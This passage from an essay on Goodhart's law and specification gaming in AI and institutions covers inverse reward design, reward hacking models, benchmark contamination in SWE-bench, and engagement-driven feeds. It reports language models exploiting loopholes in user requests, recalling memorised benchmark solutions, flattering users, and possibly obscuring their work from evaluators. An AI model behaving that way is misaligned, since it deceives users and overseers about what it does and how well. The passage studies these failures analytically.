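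In Shah's example, an agent in training might think "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" and then make real diamonds. The reward would strengthen that thought, and the agent might later fill the universe with clear quartz instead of diamonds.

A hypothetical example shows how bad this could be. Suppose the agent has 1,000 units of energy, and making a diamond takes 10 units while making a clear piece of quartz takes 1. An agent that values transparent rocks would make 1,000 pieces of quartz and no diamonds. It would honestly report complete success, without having fooled its own judgement. A score-seeking agent whose evaluator reliably recognised diamonds would make 100 diamonds. The safer design in Turner's comparison does worse here because its value is wrong and the other agent's evaluator is sound.

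After talking further with Byrnes, Turner concluded that they had only seemed to disagree because his writing was unclear. He added a note to his essay saying that he was criticising agents that mainly or only optimise the evaluator's output, not every agent that uses an evaluator. This resolves Byrnes's complaint about evaluators, but not the conflict with the programmer.

Turner came closer to answering that point in another discussion. He said that if he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for ways their tastes differ. He granted that an agent with very different values could still make plans that are bad for people, but he considered this a different problem from the optimiser's curse.

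Turner is right that the quartz agent isn't looking for differences between quartz and diamond. But it is looking for transparent rocks that take little energy to produce, and this leads it to one of those differences, because the properties it doesn't value take extra energy. Its search puts much the same pressure on "transparent" as on any proxy that leaves out something resource-intensive. Changing what the agent wants changes which errors it has a reason to look for, but it doesn't make the specification correct. Turner himself said that an agent acting on bad values would kill people.

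Turner thinks values can be imprecise in many ways without doing harm. A person who likes sweets may have thousands of small habits of thought about them, and losing the one that makes his mouth water at the word wouldn't stop him from liking sweets. But if the idea of a flower replaced the idea of a sweet in all those habits, he would eat flowers when he was hungry. A commenter saw no way to rule out that a small change in these habits could suddenly make a terrible plan attractive. Turner agreed that sudden changes like this would happen, and said he wanted to understand which differences cause them.

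Another commenter expected that a sufficiently reflective agent whose values were a loose collection of habits would work out what the habits were for, write this down as a single objective and optimise it as hard as it could. The objective might be quite unlike what anyone would have expected from the habits, as when a kind person becomes an extreme utilitarian.

The most detailed argument for the value-acting design is that fewer things have to go right. For a score-seeking agent to make diamonds, it must seek the scores of the intended evaluator, and that evaluator must withstand everything the agent can think of. A value-acting agent only has to value diamonds. Shah replied that training a value-acting agent also requires a reliable evaluator, because if the trainers reward the agent for holding a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, they teach it to value pictures.

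Turner argues that the evaluator used to train an agent that acts on values only has to be right about what happens in training, while a score-seeking agent's evaluator has to be right about every plan the agent can imagine. An evaluator that errs once in a million times would probably make no errors in 100,000 training situations, but about a million among a trillion plans. This difference helps if the errors are rare and scattered, but not if the evaluator can never tell quartz from diamond. For that reason, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner's sketch of how to train an agent that acts on values, has the trainers swap the diamond for other objects and penalise the agent for approaching them.

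Shah and the commenter who had counted the requirements ended up agreeing that understanding an agent's reasons for its plans would help with either design, and that it wasn't obvious which design was more promising. The commenter still favoured value-acting agents, because a score-seeking agent stays safe only as long as something outside it prevents it from cheating. Shah said he would take the score-seeking agent if he had to choose. He argued that people don't yet know what they would want an AI system to value, and that an evaluator can give its highest rating to a plan that helps them find out.

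## A specification used as evidence, message or description

If Shah is right that people don't yet know what they would want an AI system to value, any specification they write will be incomplete, and an agent might serve them better by not maximising it. The agent could instead treat the specification as evidence about the goal, or as a message from someone with ordinary purposes. A specification can also describe choices a person makes anyway, or serve as a measure people monitor without basing decisions on it. In each of these uses, the specification can still come under optimisation pressure again.

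### Evidence about what the author wanted

Engineers who write a reward function usually have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in those situations. The agent can then rely on the reward in similar situations and doubt it elsewhere.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to encounter only dirt and grass, so the value her reward function gives to lava is arbitrary. A robot that maximises this function may drive through lava because that route is shorter.

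Their robot instead asks which goals would have led Alice to write what she wrote. It assumes that she probably chose a reward function that produces good behaviour, by her own standards, in the world she had in mind:

P(written reward | goal) ∝ exp(β × the goal value of the behaviour it produces there)

A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, given the reward that Alice wrote.

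An example with invented numbers shows what the robot learns. Suppose Alice's test world has two routes, one over 10 squares of dirt and one over 6 squares of grass. Her goal could be any of the four in the table, which gives the value of crossing one square of each kind under each goal. The robot considers the four equally likely at first, and β is 0.25. Alice can write down any of them as the reward, and she writes A.

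| Possible goal | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Better route in the test world | Probability after Alice writes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | −1 | Dirt | 33.2% |
| B | −1 | −3 | −51 | Dirt | 33.2% |
| C | −1 | −3 | 49 | Dirt | 33.2% |
| D | −3 | −1 | −1 | Grass | 0.3% |

If Alice's goal were D, writing A would send the robot over the dirt and lose her 24 points, so she would write A only about once in 400 times. The robot can therefore nearly rule out D. But A, B and C all produce the same behaviour in a world without lava, so the robot has learned nothing about lava.

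After its release, the robot can cross 10 squares of dirt, or take a short cut over 5 squares of dirt and one of lava. The short cut is worth −6 under A, −56 under B and 44 under C, an average of about −6, while the dirt route averages about −10. A robot that maximises the expected reward therefore drives into the lava, as it would if it took A literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising an average over several possible goals is the same as maximising the average goal, and here the average goal gives lava a value of −1, the same value Alice wrote.

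Their robot avoids this by choosing the route with the best worst case. The short cut could be worth as little as −56 and the dirt route no less than −30, so it takes the dirt route. In simulated grid worlds, robots of this kind avoided lava far more often than literal ones, even when they had no label for lava and had to work from raw sensor readings.

The same caution would also make the robot avoid a pot of gold. Which option has the better worst case also depends on where each goal's scale starts. Suppose route P is worth 3 and route Q is worth 1 under one possible goal, while P is worth 5 and Q is worth 6 under another. P has the better worst case. But only differences in value matter under each goal, so the robot could equally well measure everything relative to Q. P is then worth 2 or −1 and Q is always worth 0, so Q has the better worst case. In the experiments, measuring relative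 to the behaviour expected in the test world worked best.

The robot still searches for the plan that does best by the goals it infers, so optimisation pressure returns through those goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method can't be expected to work unless the robot's initial list includes something close to the true goal. They also assume a simple kind of designer error and leave systematic mistakes to later work. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes only that the robot has some prior belief about the true reward and can update it, which allows for a prior that leaves out the true goal. If Alice's real goal is missing from the list, a more capable robot will find stranger plans that do well by every goal on it.

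### Errors that are as likely to help as to harm

The lava example is a case of a more general argument. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong writes the goal as

*U* = *V* + *W*

where *V* is the proxy and *W* is whatever must be added to it to give the goal. Suppose an agent knows that its proxy is probably wrong, but considers every possible *W* exactly as likely as its opposite, −*W*. For any plan, the possible values of *W* then average zero. The plan with the highest expected *U* is therefore the one with the highest *V*, so the agent knowingly maximises a flawed proxy.

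People usually also know that pushing a proxy too far makes things worse. Armstrong's example is a nail factory whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. An agent that controlled the world's metal production would make huge numbers of them but very few usable nails. Nobody believes that people have the mirror-image goal from his reverse Goodhart problem (2*V* − *U* in this notation). This knowledge rules out some possibilities for *W* without ruling out their opposites, so the errors no longer cancel.

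| Plan | Proxy *V* | Goal *U* if *W* is negative at the extreme | Goal *U* if *W* is positive at the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one machine | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Turn all available metal into straight pieces | 10 | −10 | 30 |

With these invented values, an agent that thinks both columns equally likely expects 10 from the last plan and chooses it. If it learns that maximising the proxy is worse than carrying on as now, it can rule out the last column and adds one machine instead. Armstrong notes that the restriction is tighter for a more powerful agent. If maximisation raises the proxy by 10 and the goal still falls, *W* must have fallen by more than 10, or by more than 1,000 if the agent could raise the proxy by 1,000.

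A commenter objected that a single fact like this achieves very little. Suppose the factory could also turn nearly all the metal into straight pieces by another method, with a proxy value of 9.9. Unless the agent knows that the two methods fail for related reasons, it still expects the new method's errors to cancel, so it expects a value of 9.9 and chooses that method over adding a machine.

Another commenter asked how an agent that knew only the proxy could estimate the proxy's errors, since this requires information about the goal that the proxy doesn't contain. Armstrong agreed that the restriction is not enough to identify a good goal, and that the agent would need other information.

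His earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, shows how much difference such information can make. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. It knows that people care about five particular variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Spending on a variable has diminishing returns. The table assumes that a variable's value is the square root of the spending on it, so 200 units raise it to about 14.

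| | Agent that maximises the five known variables | Agent that maximises the expected average of all 105 that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each known variable | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| Value of each uncertain variable | 0 | 0.8 |
| Expected average of the 105 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

Both agents maximise expected value, but one of them takes into account that its list of what people care about is incomplete.

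Armstrong then makes some of the uncertain variables much harder to raise. An agent that maximises the average almost ignores these, although people may care about them a great deal. Maximising the lowest of the 105 variables that matter instead makes the agent far more cautious. With 40 hard-to-raise variables, the chance that people care about none of them is just over 1%, so the agent raises all 1,005 variables to the same level.

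The agent could do this only because somebody had given it the list. It would devote nothing to a 1,006th variable that people cared about, so that variable would end up at its minimum, as the omitted features do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Armstrong accepts that the list is hard to draw up. He also mentions variables that people may want to be either high or low. If the agent considers both equally likely, the case is symmetrical again and it ignores the variable. He concedes that the model doesn't cover adversaries or values that change over time.

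### A message to someone who interprets it

Nearly every instruction one person gives another is incomplete, yet households and large firms still get things done. This suggests that acting on an incomplete specification does not always do serious harm. The reason may be that people mostly use instructions to pick out something the recipient already knows how to do.

Suppose someone writes "the best olive oil you can find" on a shopping list. The shopper knows about a £90 bottle in a specialist shop across town, but he buys a £12 bottle from the supermarket. If the request had been for "some olive oil", he would have bought the £4 bottle. The writer expected less than the literal best, and both people are happy with the £12 bottle.

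The list affected what he bought, so it put some pressure on the choice. But if he would otherwise have picked one of three supermarket bottles at random, that pressure is at most ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. He won't search every shop in the country, because he treats "best" as a hint about which of his usual options to take.

Using instructions this way is clumsy, because a writer who wants something between two of the reader's usual options gets whichever is nearer. It also works only if the reader's habits and common sense suit the writer, since the instruction does little more than coordinate them. The Texarkana contractors' pay gave them a reason to follow their instructions literally.

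Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way listeners interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Their robot similarly considers what else Alice could have written.

Some developers ask language models to interpret instructions in this way. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, quotes a rule from the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour. Under this rule, a model should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and ask for clarification if the intent is unclear. The rule also applies to the Model Spec itself, which a model should interpret with OpenAI's broader aim of benefiting humanity in mind. But the model should never pursue that aim directly unless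 somebody explicitly tells it to. OpenAI is trying to get models to use the aim to interpret its rules without maximising it.

Models don't always interpret instructions so helpfully. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model has several objects and is told to keep as many as possible while complying with a user's request. The user asks for "some" of the objects. A model that hands over exactly one has arguably complied, though the user probably wanted more. To check whether such a model had misunderstood, the researchers also asked it whether the user wanted one object or more than one. They found that models do exploit the ambiguity, though some did so only in certain cases.

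The user's request works as a message only while the model has no strong reason to read it narrowly. In this experiment, the instruction to keep as many objects as possible gives the model such a reason. Similarly, a shopper who could keep the change might buy the £4 bottle.

A model can also miss the point of a message without gaining anything by it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that deployed models often respond to the literal content of a message and miss what the sender was trying to achieve. The researchers looked for the sender's intent using *probes*, simple programs that read information from a model's internal activity. They found it in all six models studied, even when the sender never stated it, but three of the six failed to act on it by default. The study covers only one intent, and it suggests that the models may differ as much in how inclined they are to offer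 feedback as in their ability. Still, it shows that a literal reply does not by itself establish that a model misunderstood or was looking for a loophole.

### A description of choices

In decision theory, a utility function can be a record of what somebody prefers. A *representation theorem* states that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function. One axiom is *transitivity*, which requires that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water.

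Suppose someone has these preferences and is indifferent between getting coffee for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of water. If tea has a utility of 1 and water 0, coffee must have a utility of 0.6. On this account, tea has the highest number because she prefers it, and the number isn't her reason for choosing it.

Goodhart's law doesn't seem to apply to a function of this kind. The function can't diverge from her preferences, because they define it, and she can satisfy the axioms without ever writing it down. Neth considers whether people could avoid harmful proxies by making their preferences consistent, without specifying a utility function.

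He replies that this gives "extremely thin normative guidance". The axioms require consistency but do not restrict the goals of a person or machine. An AI system could satisfy all of them and still kill everyone. Maximising a proxy also satisfies them, since it is one way of maximising a utility function. A Texarkana contractor who always preferred higher test scores, whatever happened to the children's education, would be consistent.

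Neth also considers an AI system that satisfies the axioms and learns people's preferences. He thinks learning their preferences is no easier than constructing a good proxy, because the theorems show that, under suitable assumptions, it is equivalent to learning their utility functions.

Optimisation pressure returns when someone infers a utility function from past choices and gives it to an agent to maximise. Suppose a woman works about 40 hours a week and accepts overtime only if it pays more than £15 an hour. The formula "pay minus £15 for each hour worked" describes these choices accurately. Her present job, at £17 an hour, scores 80. An agent that maximises the formula would replace it with a 120-hour week at £16 an hour, which scores 120, although she had never had to decide about a week that long.

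### A measure that people only watch

The school authority's filing cabinet was the clearest case of a measure that puts no pressure on anything. Machine learning researchers try to create something similar with a *held-out test set*, examples they keep out of training and use to check how well a program works on new data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says researchers should ideally keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of their analysis. If they use it repeatedly to choose between models, the winner's score will be subject to the optimiser's curse.

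The size of the error depends on how researchers use the test results. Suppose 1,000 programs answer a test set of 10,000 yes-or-no questions at random. Each program is right about half the time, but the best will score about 51.6% by luck. If a researcher reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and lets all 1,000 vote on each question, the combined program will score about 60% on the test set but still only 50% on new questions.

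Picking the best of 1,000 programs applies about 10 bits of pressure. Deciding separately whether to reverse each program's answers can apply up to 1,000 bits, one for each decision. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a similar experiment, in which an analyst selects variables using held-out data and then tests the result on the same data. Until then, the only known safe method was to collect fresh data each time an analysis depended on earlier results. These examples suggest that, in general, each decision that depends on a measure applies some pressure to it. Looking at the score adds none unless it changes what somebody does next.

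For years, researchers went against the textbook's advice. Thousands of papers reported results on the same few test sets, and many groups adjusted their models to improve those results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined how much this had distorted results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets, on which they tested a decade's worth of models.

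Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues argue that this drop was mostly not caused by overuse of the old test sets. If researchers had fitted their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each percentage point gained on the old CIFAR-10 images went with about 1.7 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The new images seem to have been slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy on ImageNet returned almost to its original level.

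The models' scores therefore overstated how well they would do on slightly different images, but choosing models by their scores still picked out the better ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found much the same in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on one part of a test set during the competition, and their scores on a hidden part decide the final ranking. The two scores usually agreed closely. Among the top submissions, they differed more often than chance would explain, but typically by less than one percentage point of accuracy.

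The exceptions mostly had unusual data. One competition had only 90 examples in the visible part of its test set. With so few examples, the best of 1,000 random yes-or-no programs would score about 67%.

Large test sets explain part of this good record. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes another part to the similarity of researchers' models. Similar models tend to get the same examples right, so choosing among a thousand of them gives fewer chances for one to score well by luck than choosing among a thousand unrelated models. The paper also cites an argument by Blum and Hardt that researchers learn less from a test set if they check only whether a model beats the previous best.

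Optimisation can go too far even on ordinary tasks. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied the automatic adjustment of a program's settings to improve its score on validation data. It found signs of excessive tuning in about 40% of runs.

A more recent case, SWE-bench Verified, turned out worse. OpenAI released this set of 500 programming problems from public software projects in August 2024, and many developers reported scores on it when they launched models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting these scores. Its engineers had examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests rejected correct solutions that didn't use a particular function name, and others checked for features that the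 problem never mentioned.

These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Above that level, a higher score mostly requires passing tests that are almost impossible without inside knowledge.

Models had some of that knowledge. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks its engineers considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the problem didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's release notes. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could each reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions.

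It is hard to say how much of this failure came from people pursuing the score. The faulty tests were there from the start. The solutions were public, so they could get into a model's training data without anyone intending to raise its score. Developers also had a reason to prefer models with high scores, which would favour models that had seen the solutions, but the audit doesn't measure this effect. In John and colleagues' terms, the failure was at least partly open. Kaggle's competitors, by contrast, could not see the answers in the hidden part of the test.

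OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is possible partly because some of those tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass.

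Neth thinks it is often reasonable for critics of AI to reject a test that a system has just passed, though they are often accused of moving the goalposts. This is because a benchmark is only a proxy for intelligence, and people discover its flaws when a system passes it without being generally intelligent. Replacing a faulty programming benchmark is often reasonable for the same reason, but each replacement also needs checking.

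The rule about decisions also applies to the authority's cabinet. If the authority opens the cabinet once, to decide whether to keep paying teachers by results, it applies at most one bit of pressure, provided the two decisions were equally likely beforehand. If it opens the cabinet every month and changes the lessons until the scores go up, it is using the filed scores much as the engineers used them to train the tutoring program.

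## Specifications the principal would not accept as their own goal

The authority that pays teachers by test scores never believed that scores were all it wanted. It would not *endorse* the scores, meaning that it would not accept them on reflection as a statement of its own goal. In other cases, people act as though they endorse a measure and reject it only when they stop to think, as many do with the time they spend on social media. People can also start with richer aims and gradually replace them with the measure.

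### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects examples of organisations that reward behaviour they don't want. An American insurance company gave outstanding employees a 5% raise, nearly everybody else 4%, and people guilty of gross negligence 3%. But anyone absent or late three times in six months could lose the whole raise. The company got good attendance rather than the good work it hoped for.

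In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 if they judged an elderly or disabled person incapacitated, and $125 if they judged the person competent. Of 598 cases that began and ended in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. The figures don't show how much the fees affected the verdicts, because most of these people may really have been incapacitated. But the fees rewarded verdicts of incapacity, and the county presumably didn't want as many of those as possible.

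Kerr suggests four causes. Managers like simple numerical standards, they reward whatever is easy to see, and they sometimes put fairness ahead of efficiency. The fourth is hypocrisy, where the person giving the reward gets what they want and only claims to want something else. A company that talks about quality and pays for speed may prefer speed, so public statements alone don't show what a principal endorses.

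Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be sensible. For example, a hospital might pay surgeons for each operation and rely on their professional conscience to turn away patients who don't need one.

### Why a weak bonus can be better than a strong one

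Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a mathematical account of when such a reward is worth using. An agent divides effort among several tasks. The principal receives the benefit *B*, and the agent bears the cost *C* of the effort. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. If only one task has a measure, principal and agent together gain

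*B* − *C* − ½ *r* α² σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure and *r* is how strongly the agent dislikes risk. The last term is the cost of making the agent's income depend partly on luck.

Suppose a teacher on a fixed wage spends 10 hours a week on skills that the test covers and 16 hours on discussion, writing and curiosity, which it doesn't. The value to the children is the product of the two numbers, so neither kind of teaching is worth much without the other. If she is offered a bonus of α units, she spends 2α more hours on tested skills, taking α hours from the other teaching and α from her evenings. The extra strain and the risk to her income each make her worse off by α².

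| Bonus α | Hours on tested skills | Hours on the rest | Value to the children | Cost of strain and risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 180 | 2 | 178 |
| 3 | 16 | 13 | 208 | 18 | 190 |
| 6 | 22 | 10 | 220 | 72 | 148 |
| 10 | 30 | 6 | 180 | 200 | −20 |

A small bonus for test scores helps because the teacher had been neglecting the tested skills and because it gets her to work longer, so even an authority that would be appalled by a school devoted entirely to the test can have good reason to pay one. The best bonus is 2.75. At 6, the total is already lower than with no bonus. Raising the bonus from 6 to 10 also makes the children worse off, though they still do better than with no bonus.

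The best bonus is zero for a teacher who starts with 20 hours on tested skills and 10 on the rest. The value to the children is 200 without a bonus, and a bonus of 1 lowers it to 198 before any costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even if good measures exist and agents respond strongly to pay, which is what opponents of paying teachers by test scores had argued. More generally, the harder it is to measure the tasks that compete for an agent's attention, the weaker the bonus for the measured task should be.

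They also suggest dividing the work, so that one teacher could teach the tested skills for a large bonus while another taught everything else for a fixed wage. Their model may also explain why a publication pays freelance writers by the word and its own reporters a fixed wage.

### Reward hacking as an incomplete contract

Prendergast (1999) traces this kind of gaming to the lack of a measure that covers a worker's whole contribution. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't state what the agent should do in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats a faulty reward function as an incomplete contract between the designer and the AI system. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes that work as mostly conceptual.

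Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to turn the idea into a theorem. In their model, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many qualities of its work, and the evaluator rewards only some of them. The agent behaves as if it gave each quality one of two weights:

- λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluator rewards the quality
- (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluator ignores it

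Here *w* is the weight the principal gives the quality and *r* is the weight the evaluator gives it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang call the agent's weight divided by *w* the *distortion index*.

Suppose a medical chatbot has λ = 0.5, and its developer gives accuracy, a pleasant manner and mentioning risks a weight of 1 each. The evaluator gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and a pleasant manner 1.6, and ignores whether the chatbot mentions risks. The indices are then 0.9, 1.3 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the chatbot puts about 29% of its effort into accuracy, 61% into being pleasant and 9% into mentioning risks, although the developer wanted a third for each. Wang and Huang explain the flattery common in language models this way.

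They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation ignores and falls short of the best possible result. They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable because no evaluation can cover everything. They also claim that their assumptions are ones no alignment researcher should deny.

They assume that the evaluator's output has fewer dimensions than the quality of the work, and then treat the missing dimensions as qualities that earn no reward. This is more questionable than they suggest, because in their model the principal's own goal is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. If an evaluator reported only this number, an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly.

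Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that a single score loses nearly all the information about the work. It does, but the agent doesn't need to reconstruct every quality from the score. It only needs the score to rise when the work gets better overall. The result therefore depends on the evaluator weighting some qualities wrongly or leaving them out, which is very likely in practice but doesn't follow from the number of outputs.

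Their second main claim is that hacking gets worse without limit as agents acquire more tools. Each tool adds a quality to check (whether the agent used it correctly), and each pair of tools can add another, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Evaluation budgets don't grow that fast, so the share of qualities that evaluators cover falls towards zero.

The damage need not keep growing. The table assumes that every pair of tools adds a quality, evaluators cover five qualities per tool, all weights are 1, and quality again grows with the square root of effort.

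| Tools | Qualities | Qualities evaluated | Value lost if λ = 0.5 | Value lost if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 3.5% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 90% |

With λ = 0.5, the loss rises and then falls. Evaluation still draws too much effort to the qualities it covers, but these become a tiny part of the work, and the agent divides the rest of its effort exactly as the principal would. The loss keeps rising only if the agent is driven entirely by evaluation, a case Wang and Huang exclude. They assume that any motive other than the reward is the principal's own goal with the correct weights, which is generous for a trained AI system.

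The distortion index is still useful for ranking qualities by how badly an agent is likely to neglect them. But because total effort is fixed, a quality with an index below 1 can get too much effort, contrary to Wang and Huang's claim that it gets too little. With indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the first two qualities take up the effort that the last one loses, and each gets about 43% of the total instead of a third. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a capable enough agent would start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate.

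### Choices that people disown

The authority knows from the start that the test isn't its goal. The designer of a news feed may not realise that the measure differs from the goal, because the measure comes from the users' own behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A kind host might refill the bowl, although the guest would rather he took it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would not have minded a refill.

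Their model splits a user into an impulsive self, "system 1", and a reflective self, "system 2", whose preferences count as the user's real ones. The reflective self decides whether to visit a platform and wants to see a limited number of items. But each item has a probability *p* of tempting the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". If an item is worth *v* on average, the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere, and *q* is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more, then on average

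items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 1.5, a user views 10 items and gains 5 if she is never tempted. If *p* is 0.5, she views 11 and gains 4, and if *p* is 0.8, she views 14 and gains 1. At *p* = 5/6, she views 15 and gains nothing. If the platform makes its content any more tempting, she stops visiting.

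A platform that could see only how long a user's visits lasted would think it was serving her increasingly well until she left. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that this platform wants only to make its users happy, so the failure comes from misreading their behaviour and would occur even without advertising revenue. They prove that when moreishness is all that changes, the content that produces the longest visits leaves the user no better off than if the platform didn't exist. It can't leave her worse off on average, because in the model she correctly predicts her own weakness before each visit, though real users may predict theirs less accurately.

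Tempting content can also be better. Suppose the value of an item rises to 1.5 + 0.4*p*. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, the user's gain grows from 5 to 6 and her visits lengthen from 10 items to 11, so engagement is a good guide to her gain over this range. If the platform keeps raising *p*, visits reach a maximum of about 18.6 items, where she again gains nothing. The length of her visits doesn't show when her gain begins to fall.

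*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined how far Twitter's feed departed from what users said they wanted. It studied 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted engagement, would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

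The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
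| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, users' behaviour conflicted with their stated wishes. But users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so the study doesn't show that they rejected the feed as a whole.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about twenty tweets per person by whether that person said they had wanted to see them. The ten highest-ranked tweets were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about as common. People may therefore also disown the preferences they state in a survey if they think about them longer.

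The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study compared feeds at a single point in time. Half of the tweets available for re-ranking came from the engagement algorithm, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might find friendlier ones from the other political side.

### When the measure becomes the goal

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a process that changes people's values themselves. It happens when somebody with rich or still unformed values meets a simplified version of them and lets that version, unaltered, dominate their decisions. Nguyen introduces it with the story of two people who wore fitness trackers on a European holiday with a friend, who was a relative of Nguyen's. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target.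 Value capture differs from surrogation, in which a manager mistakes a measure for the strategy behind it, because people can knowingly let a metric dominate their decisions.

Nguyen's main example is the law school rankings published by *US News and World Report*, whose effects the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, choosing a school made many students think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most seemed to want the "best" school, meaning the one with the highest rank. The schools changed too, but they may only have been protecting their donations and applications. Some students had a practical reason to follow the rankings because employers looked at them, but Espeland and Sauder found that most seemed to care about rank for its own sake.

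A person can use a metric without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel healthier can aim for a number of steps for a few months, then drop the target if she doesn't feel healthier. She still judges the target by her own idea of health. By contrast, an academic may still say he values truth while judging each of his articles by its citations. Nguyen calls this "application capture", because the metric determines what the academic does without changing how he describes his values.

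Nguyen argues that values work better when people adjust them to their own experience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and came home happy. A large institution can't make such adjustments for each person, because it needs a metric that means the same thing everywhere. On this argument, a better metric wouldn't solve the problem, and neither would consent, because a person can freely choose a value that doesn't suit them.

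One objection is that simple metrics help people do things they would otherwise fail to do. Many people who have failed to exercise on their own buy a fitness tracker in the hope that the number will motivate them. Groups need clear targets even more. Nguyen describes how the humanities departments at his university agreed to press for 5% more posts and 20% more representation of people of colour among the staff. He would have liked to include creative work, but nobody could have tracked it over the years as the representatives changed.

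Nguyen accepts much of this. He thinks a shared, precise target is worth its drawbacks for cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, but probably not for fitness or music. He proposes "value federalism", by analogy with federal government. People would set some values together on a large scale and others locally or for themselves.

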